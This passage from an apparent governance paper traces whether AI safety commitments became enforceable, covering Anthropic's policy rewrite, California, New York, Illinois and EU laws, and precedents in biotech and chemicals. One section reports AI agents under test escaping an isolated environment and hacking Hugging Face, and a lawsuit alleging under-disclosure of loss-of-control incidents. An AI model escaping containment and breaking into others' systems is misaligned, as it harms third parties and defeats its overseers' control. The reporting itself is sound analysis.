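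Anthropic had loosened some of the details by then. In October 2024 it admitted finishing a round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval led to rushed work. Version 2.2 took effect in May 2025, the month Anthropic first applied its third level of safeguards, and no longer required that level to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that its models were not dangerous enough to need this protection. Both reasons are plausible, but both changes eased a requirement at about the time Anthropic had to meet it.

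On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy altogether. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The demanding part, that a developer should make a strong argument that its models will not cause a catastrophe, is among the industry recommendations. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still current in early December, says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the February rewrite the policy's most significant update yet.

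Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change in the post announcing it. Its tests could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. The models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory studies might have settled the question, but more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped. Some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place alone, and a RAND report described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". In the introduction to the policy, Anthropic added that if only careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

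The difficulty with testing limits what specific wording can achieve, because a precise threshold is of little use if nobody can measure it. The argument about competitors is a weaker reason for changing course. Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and it made the promise partly in the hope that they would follow. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did, adopting broadly similar frameworks within months.

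Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. The first is when it is clearly ahead of everyone else, and the promise then lasts only until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and it has yet to match them. Neither situation includes a close race with a rival that lacks strong safety measures, when Anthropic would lose the most by pausing. OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause had a similar gap, since it did not apply while OpenAI believed it was ahead.

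Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had to keep it, although Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders concluded it had broken its commitments. The company wrote that it wanted to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels. It published a list of changes and an explanation, whereas OpenAI never explained why its new principles left out the stop-and-assist clause. Anthropic's old wording was also specific enough for everyone to see what was gone.

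On the day Anthropic published the rewritten policy, the defence secretary gave it three days to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic kept the limits despite serious consequences for the company. They were two contract terms that it had no means of monitoring. The promise to pause had thresholds, scheduled tests and an officer responsible for carrying out the policy, yet it did not last. This counts against the view that principles failed because they lacked detail and accountability, although the officer worked for Anthropic and could not have penalised it.

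The rewrite did add some specific targets, which Anthropic calls public goals rather than hard commitments. One was to build, by 1 January 2027, a system as good at finding ways around Anthropic's safeguards as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026. Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal, which did not require it to give up any business.

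On 30 November, nine months after removing its duty to pause, Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks to work on security. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied" by January. The pause covers only the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), while the old promise also covered training. It came as the company faced growing criticism from AI safety advocates, and its shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The policy allowed the pause but did not require it, so Anthropic would not have broken a promise by releasing the model on schedule.

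### California turns the frameworks into a duty

California was the first American state to make such frameworks compulsory. Its law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires each large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). A developer counts as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Large developers must review their frameworks every year and publish material changes within 30 days.

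Company practice fairly clearly influenced the law. Anthropic wrote that voluntary policies like its own had helped to inform it. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but Stelling and colleagues also observed that new legislation increasingly relies on the frameworks. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* gives a more direct source, the recommendations of an expert group that the governor had convened. According to the National Law Review's summary, the framework must explain how the company secures "unreleased model weights", and the White House commitments had used almost the same phrase. Securing those weights was the promise with the lowest score, and large developers must now explain to the public how they do it.

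Legislators made having a framework a legal duty but left its contents to the company. SB 53 sets no limit on acceptable risk and never requires a pause. In 2024 the governor had vetoed a stricter bill by Wiener, and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that industry lobbying had weakened SB 53 as well. Anthropic rewrote its policy eight weeks after the law took effect, and nothing in the law prevented this. The company also describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so breaking its better-known promises would not automatically break the law.

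Only the state's attorney general can enforce SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the state will publish only anonymised totals, so most people will not learn which company reported what.

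Within six weeks, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation, saying OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in breach of OpenAI's own framework. OpenAI disputed this, and the attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating (Fortune, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim*, 2026). Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law requires a company to "just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it (Fortune).

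A more serious case followed in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state did not think this met SB 53's threshold for reporting. The law's definition of a critical incident depends mostly on deaths, injuries or a risk of catastrophe, and the break-in had caused no deaths or injuries.

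The attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack, and that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta is asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices, give up any profits from them and pay $2,500 for each violation. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

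The suit is close to what Marchant suggested in 2019, that regulators could use laws on deceptive business practices against companies that broke their voluntary codes. Bonta argues that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive. If the court agrees, specific promises will become easier to enforce, because a judge can compare them with what the company did. They will also become riskier to make. For now the claims are allegations, and by early December the state had announced no penalty under SB 53.

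### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois followed California's model. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies an emphasis on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports in all three laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue. They must publish a framework, and they must report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Developers can already register with the state.

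The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban was the part of the bill most like the Seoul promise not to deploy. The governor negotiated amendments that removed it but kept the procedures, and that brought the text closer to California's.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. The audit requirement goes beyond what most companies had promised, since the White House commitments left them to report on themselves. Neither state can have enforced its law yet.

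### Europe's voluntary code with a law behind it

The EU combined the two approaches. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to do it. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in some other way that it meets the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

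That chapter adopted the framework companies already used and weakened it less than California did. A signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but must justify them to the European Commission's AI Office and agrees to go ahead with a model only if the risks meet them. So in Europe, Anthropic still has something like the commitment it removed from its own policy.

These duties are separate from the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which the EU has postponed. They began on 2 August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It had not publicly fined anyone by early December 2026. It would be a good test of the system if a company chose a very lenient standard for acceptable risk, because the Commission would have to decide whether to overrule it.

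### Evaluators inside the companies

Published documents leave out much of what any regulator would need to know about what happens inside a laboratory. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners American regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. The four organisations that OpenAI admitted in November work within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

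This access could fix the main weakness of the White House study. If a company has not described a programme against insider threats, someone inside the company can find out whether it has one. They can also compare public statements with private ones, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's figures on how much AI was speeding up its research.

Unlike a bank examiner, METR is not backed by a regulator that can order changes. Anthropic and OpenAI invited the evaluators and can decline to invite them again.

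Anthropic's policy requires some outside review, by reviewers who have no financial interest in the company and are free to publish their concerns. But a review of a risk report is automatic only if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic judges to have crossed its threshold for automated research. Otherwise, Anthropic must arrange one only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks, and that review can be kept private. The company can also change these rules with its board's approval. From 2028, Illinois's audits will be harder for large developers to avoid, because that would take a change in the law.

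## What predicts that a principle becomes enforceable

We call a commitment enforceable if a statute, contract or standard lets a named body penalise whoever breaks it, for example with a fine or by withdrawing a grant. Illinois's legal requirement for outside audits of large AI developers qualifies, but OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause does not, because nobody can make OpenAI honour it. The EU's postponed duties on high-risk systems also count, since the body need not have penalised anyone yet.

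### Six possible predictors

People who blame vague wording and missing accountability would expect promises to fare better when outsiders can see a breach and someone is required to check for one. Critics of ethics washing would look at what a company gives up by making a promise. Marchant's hopes for soft law rested on funders, insurers and courts that could punish a breach. The history of the AI Act suggests that having an older law to copy from helps, and the Maven protest suggests that a public dispute can force a company to make a commitment.

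| Predictor | Coded "yes" if |
|---|---|
| Visible breach | An outsider could tell that someone had broken the promise |
| Existing law | A binding rule already imposed a similar duty |
| Cheap to keep | Keeping it would not mean giving up a product, a customer, profits or a lead over rivals |
| Outside checker | A named body independent of the promiser had to check |
| Power to punish | Employees, customers, funders or courts could make a breach costly |
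| Public incident | A particular scandal or accident forced the issue |

The codes below describe each commitment as it stood when it was first made or proposed. Almost any law names a regulator and a penalty, so if we had coded commitments after they became law, the "outside checker" and "power to punish" predictors would be right by definition.

### Twelve commitments

| Commitment | Form | Visible breach | Existing law | Cheap to keep | Outside checker | Power to punish | Public incident | Enforceable by December 2026? |
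|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid unfair bias (EU guidelines) | Value | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes: AI Act, applies from 2027 |
| Keep AI under human oversight (EU guidelines) | Value | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes: AI Act, applies from 2027 |
| Protect the environment (EU guidelines) | Value | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | No: mostly voluntary |
| No state scoring of citizens (proposed EU red line) | Prohibition | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes: AI Act ban |
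| No AI that hides that it is AI (proposed EU red line) | Prohibition | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes: AI Act disclosure duty |
| No arms race in autonomous weapons (Asilomar) | Value | No | No | No | No | No | No | No: repeated only |
| Strict control of self-improving AI (Asilomar) | Value | No | No | No | No | No | No | No: company procedure |
| Stop competing and assist (OpenAI) | Procedure | No | No | No | No | No | No | No: replaced by weaker wording |
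| Spread the benefits of AGI (OpenAI) | Value | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, in part: charity law |
| No AI for weapons (Google) | Prohibition | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No: deleted |
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul, 2024) | Procedure | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes: California law |
| No dangerous models without safeguards (Anthropic, 2023) | Prohibition | No | No | No | No | No | No | No: moved to industry recommendations |
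| **Matches with the last column** | | **8** | **10** | **10** | **7** | **6** | **5** | |

A predictor matches an outcome when both are "yes" or both are "no". Six of the twelve commitments became enforceable, so always answering "no" would be right six times. Only existing law and low cost do well by that standard. Visible breach does a little better than guessing.

Google's deletion of its weapons pledge is the clearest exception to the idea that visible promises do better. "Avoid unfair bias" became a legal duty even though it was very vague. Legislators were able to make vague principles specific, at least when they had a template to work from.

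Product-safety and data-protection law provided precedents for much of the AI Act. But its drafters had no close precedent for requiring chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and California had none for requiring safety frameworks. Both requirements became law anyway, and companies can comply with them at little cost.

Expensive principles tend not to become enforceable, but OpenAI's promise to spread the benefits of AGI is an exception. It could require OpenAI to give away enormous sums, yet part of it is enforceable because OpenAI began as a charity. Environmental protection is also an exception, because European legislators left most of it to voluntary codes even though developers save money when they use less electricity. Anthropic kept its two limits on military use at great expense, but they didn't become a duty that anyone could enforce against the Pentagon.

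Only one of the twelve commitments had an outside checker, so the table provides very little evidence about their effect. Delacroix and Wagner similarly found in 2021 that none of the declarations they reviewed set up institutions or clearly assigned responsibility. A public incident also appears only once in the table. Nash, who studied codes of conduct in American industry, found that trade associations had imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public or government distrusted. A scandal may therefore explain why an industry makes a promise, but not whether anyone can enforce it.

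In this table, the form of a commitment does not predict whether it became enforceable. Exactly half of the values, half of the prohibitions and half of the procedures did. However, several commitments changed form as they became enforceable. Legislators turned the values of fairness and oversight into procedures, and a proposed ban on covert AI into a duty to disclose it.

### How much weight the table can bear

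With only twelve cases, a predictor could match most of the outcomes by chance. A predictor coded by coin toss would match at least ten of the twelve about 2% of the time, and the chance that at least one of six such predictors would do so is about 11%. The cases could also be traced only because they are well known, and a forgotten promise by a small company is less likely to have ended up in a statute.

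A bigger problem is that anyone who fills in such a table already knows the outcomes. Some of the entries could easily have been different. The EU's existing limits on automated decisions covered only part of what a ban on scoring citizens would cover. Europe has a lot of environmental law, even if little of it was about AI. Anthropic still has something like its old promise in Europe, through the code of practice. If those three entries were changed, existing law would match seven outcomes instead of ten.

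The result for low cost depends just as much on how we code the cases. European companies asked for a two-year delay to the AI Act, which suggests that they found its duties on bias and oversight costly. If we code both duties as costly and count Anthropic's promise as enforceable, the score for low cost also falls to seven.

The two predictors make the same prediction for eight of the twelve commitments. In the other four, cost correctly predicts the outcome for disclosure and safety frameworks, and existing law does so for the environment and OpenAI's charity. We therefore can't tell from the table which matters more. None of the five commitments that were costly and had no law behind them became enforceable.

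### Recombinant DNA and the power of a funder

Biologists produced an exception in the 1970s. They had learned to splice together DNA from different organisms, making what is called recombinant DNA, and some worried that they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. After a voluntary pause on certain experiments, more than 140 scientists met at Asilomar in February 1975 and agreed on conditions for going ahead. Riskier experiments would need stronger physical containment, such as airlocks, and stronger biological containment, such as bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

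The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of this research, turned these conditions into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The two best predictors in the table would have suggested that the conditions would stay voluntary, because no existing law imposed them and the most secure laboratories were expensive to build. Scientists followed the guidelines partly out of professional obligation and partly "for fear of losing NIH funding", according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

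At first, the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA bound only researchers with NIH money. Johnson (1982) explained to Congress in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that other federal agencies then agreed to require compliance from the researchers they funded. *Innovation in biosafety oversight* notes that an institution with any federal funding for recombinant DNA research must now follow the guidelines in all such work, including projects it pays for itself.

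Accounts differ on whether companies complied voluntarily. Johnson wrote that most had decided to comply, but the National Library of Medicine reports that the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies used their regulatory powers to compel the few private laboratories then using the technique to do so.

Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate the research between 1976 and 1979, and none passed. The National Library of Medicine attributes this to divisions in Congress, while *Innovation in biosafety oversight* attributes it partly to the guidelines' success. If the paper is right, a set of principles became enforceable and also took the place of a statute, so both supporters and critics of soft law could cite the case.

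The guidelines also became much easier to follow. About 80% of experiments used one laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*, and after several years without harmful effects, NIH exempted research with that strain in July 1981. In April 1981, two scientists, including the Nobel laureate David Baltimore, had proposed making the guidelines voluntary and abolishing all penalties. NIH's advisory committee considered this and several compromises, and in February 1982 voted 17 to 3 to keep the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. We cannot know whether researchers would have tolerated the original, stricter rules for decades.

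The guidelines were still mandatory in August 2026, as a "term and condition of award" (NIH, 2026). NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* describes a draft that will replace them once it is final. NIH took comments on the draft until 19 October. The draft would keep the funding condition, extend it to unmodified microbes that cause human disease, and drop genetically modified plants. It would also require institutions to post incident reports on a public website, which would make it easier for outsiders to see what had gone wrong.

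AI companies raise their own money and have no equivalent of NIH, and the biologists came to doubt that their approach would work in such conditions. Blue and Hogan recount that many of the original organisers attended a follow-up workshop in 2000, where participants concluded that the 1975 model no longer suited genetics, partly because commercial interests had created conflicts of interest.

The nearest substitute is a government that buys AI. The Regulatory Review's *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent* found the word "procurement" in only 44 of the 634 soft-law programmes that Gutierrez and Marchant collected. In most of the relevant statements, governments were advising themselves on buying AI. A large customer can also use its power to weaken commitments, as the Pentagon did when it demanded clauses allowing any lawful use.

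### The Belmont Report came after the rules

The order of events does not fit well with the common claim that the Belmont Report's principles became law. The report, which a national commission wrote for the US government, names three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice.

In 1972 the Associated Press revealed that government researchers had left Black men with syphilis untreated in the Tuskegee study. The resulting outcry helped bring about binding federal rules on human research on 30 May 1974, according to *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*. Congress created a commission that July, and it published its principles in April 1979, nearly five years after the rules.

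The government revised the rules in January 1981, so the Belmont Report could still have influenced them. *Certificates of confidentiality* states as fact that the report's principles were incorporated into the 1981 regulations. Nagai, Nakazawa and Akabayashi (2022) examined the drafting history in *The creation of the Belmont Report and its effect on ethical principles* and concluded that the report did not affect the regulations' basic provisions. The people who produced the report also disagreed when interviewed 25 years later. Several commissioners and a staff philosopher saw an effect on regulation, but others, including Tom Beauchamp, who had drafted much of the report, thought it offered only a general moral framework.

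Nagai and colleagues have the better evidence because they compared the dates and contents of successive drafts. Still, officials can absorb an idea without citing it, and the commission had already proposed three similar principles for interim use in August 1974.

The effect is easier to see in gene therapy. In 1983 NIH's recombinant DNA committee, which also oversaw the laboratory guidelines, took on the public review of proposals to treat patients by altering their genes. Its working group drew up seven questions for researchers, including how they would choose patients fairly (an application of the principle of justice), what harms and benefits were possible, and how patients or their parents would give informed consent. NIH approved the first trial in July 1990.

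The Belmont principles had their clearest effect where an existing committee could question researchers about them and delay a trial if the answers were poor. The general rules on human research also depend heavily on institutions that control something researchers need. *How Talking Became Human Subjects Research* describes scholars who risk losing funding, degrees or promotion if they defy the boards that review their projects. As with the comparison between AI and medicine, it is hard to credit the principles for what these institutions did.

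The Belmont case is also stronger evidence than the AI table that public incidents predict enforceability. The exposure of the Tuskegee study led to binding rules within two years, before there was agreement on principles. The EU's ban on nudifier apps came about in a similar way. A study that started with published principles and traced what became of them would miss both cases.

### Responsible Care

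Chemical manufacturers are a better test of whether companies keep promises, because the government measured their pollution. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion of the whole industry fell, and in 1989 the main American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to accept ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to work on reducing waste but did not specify by how much. Companies assessed themselves, and the association had not expelled any member for poor performance when researchers first studied the results.

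King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using data on 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from the government's register of toxic emissions. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below the level they estimated was normal for a plant of its size and type.

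Dirtier firms were more likely to join. In the main analysis, members then improved their relative performance more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but that comparison relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The safest reading is that they found no sign that membership helped. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a member could truthfully report great progress while doing no better than non-members.

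In a later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger followed 3,278 plants up to 2001 and tried to correct for the kinds of firm that joined the programme. They estimated that members' plants polluted 15.9% more than comparable plants whose owners were not in it.

The programme does seem to have reduced accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. They estimated that members' plants would have had 4.3 such accidents per 100 plants a year without Responsible Care and had 1.3 with it, a fall of 69%. The estimate is shaky because it is significant only at the 10% level. Members also had more accidents than non-members in the raw data, so the result depends on how well the model allows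 for their more hazardous plants.

If both results are right, the same companies kept one promise and neglected another within a single voluntary programme. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the difference to cost. Managers can prevent accidents largely by attending more closely to safety, and fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability costs. To reduce pollution, a company often has to buy equipment or redesign a process, and it may gain nothing if the pollutant is unregulated. This explanation was made after the fact, but the programme offers close to the comparison we would want for AI companies, because the motives and the lack of penalties were much the same for both promises.

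King and Lenox suspected that the programme needed penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". They contrasted it with the nuclear industry's own safety institute, which has twice shown its findings on a plant to the government regulator. In one case, the regulator inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down. The nuclear industry also had far fewer companies and less competition, so the threat of government action may not explain all of its success.

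From 2005, the chemical association required members to have a third party certify that they followed the programme. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. One possible reason is that the original codes set no target for emissions, so a certifier could confirm that a company had the right procedures without asking it to pollute less.

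King was more hopeful, writing in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that outside verification and discipline seemed to have had a positive effect. But the research King cited on environmental performance appeared in 2005, the year certification became compulsory, so it provides little evidence of what certification achieved. In the same article, King ranked penalties ahead of impartial checking as a condition for success, and the two later studies fit that ranking fairly well.

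### The best-supported predictor, and a fairer test

Of the six predictors, how burdensome a promise is to keep has the best support. It fits the AI cases in the table as well as any other predictor, and it most naturally explains why Responsible Care appears to have reduced accidents but not pollution. But the chemical studies measured conduct rather than whether a promise became enforceable, so they support this predictor only indirectly. The next best supported predictor is whether someone has the power to punish violations. It explains how the 1975 Asilomar conditions became binding even though they were burdensome, but it is almost untested in AI, where hardly any early promise could be enforced this way. There is little evidence that having an outside checker without that power predicts enforceability.

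A proper study would start from commitments not chosen for their fame. The *Soft law 2.0* database is a reasonable source because it covers more than 60 countries and regions and stops at the end of 2019, before most of the outcomes were known. Researchers could draw documents at random from 2016 to 2019, divide each into single commitments, and pick the same number from each document so that the almost 300 pages of *Ethically Aligned Design* don't outweigh a one-page company statement.

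One group of coders would then judge the predictors from the original wording and the law of that year, without seeing who issued the document. A separate group would trace what happened to each commitment, using rules fixed in advance. Two people should code every item independently, since scorers in the White House study disagreed on almost a quarter of the scores even with yes-or-no indicators. Some coders would still recognise famous wording, so the researchers could check whether the results changed without those cases.

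Repeated commitments are harder to deal with. If 40 documents in the sample promise fairness, the AI Act makes all 40 promises enforceable in Europe at once, so they are closer to one observation than to 40. The analysis would have to group commitments by subject and record outcomes separately for each jurisdiction.

The sample would also have to be fairly large. Suppose 30% of commitments that were easy to keep and 10% of those that were hard to keep became enforceable. Even if every case were independent, researchers would need about 60 of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If the true figures were 6% and 2%, they would need about 370 of each. Separating the effect of difficulty from that of existing law would require a still larger sample, because the informative cases are easy commitments that no existing law covered and hard ones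 that an older law already did.
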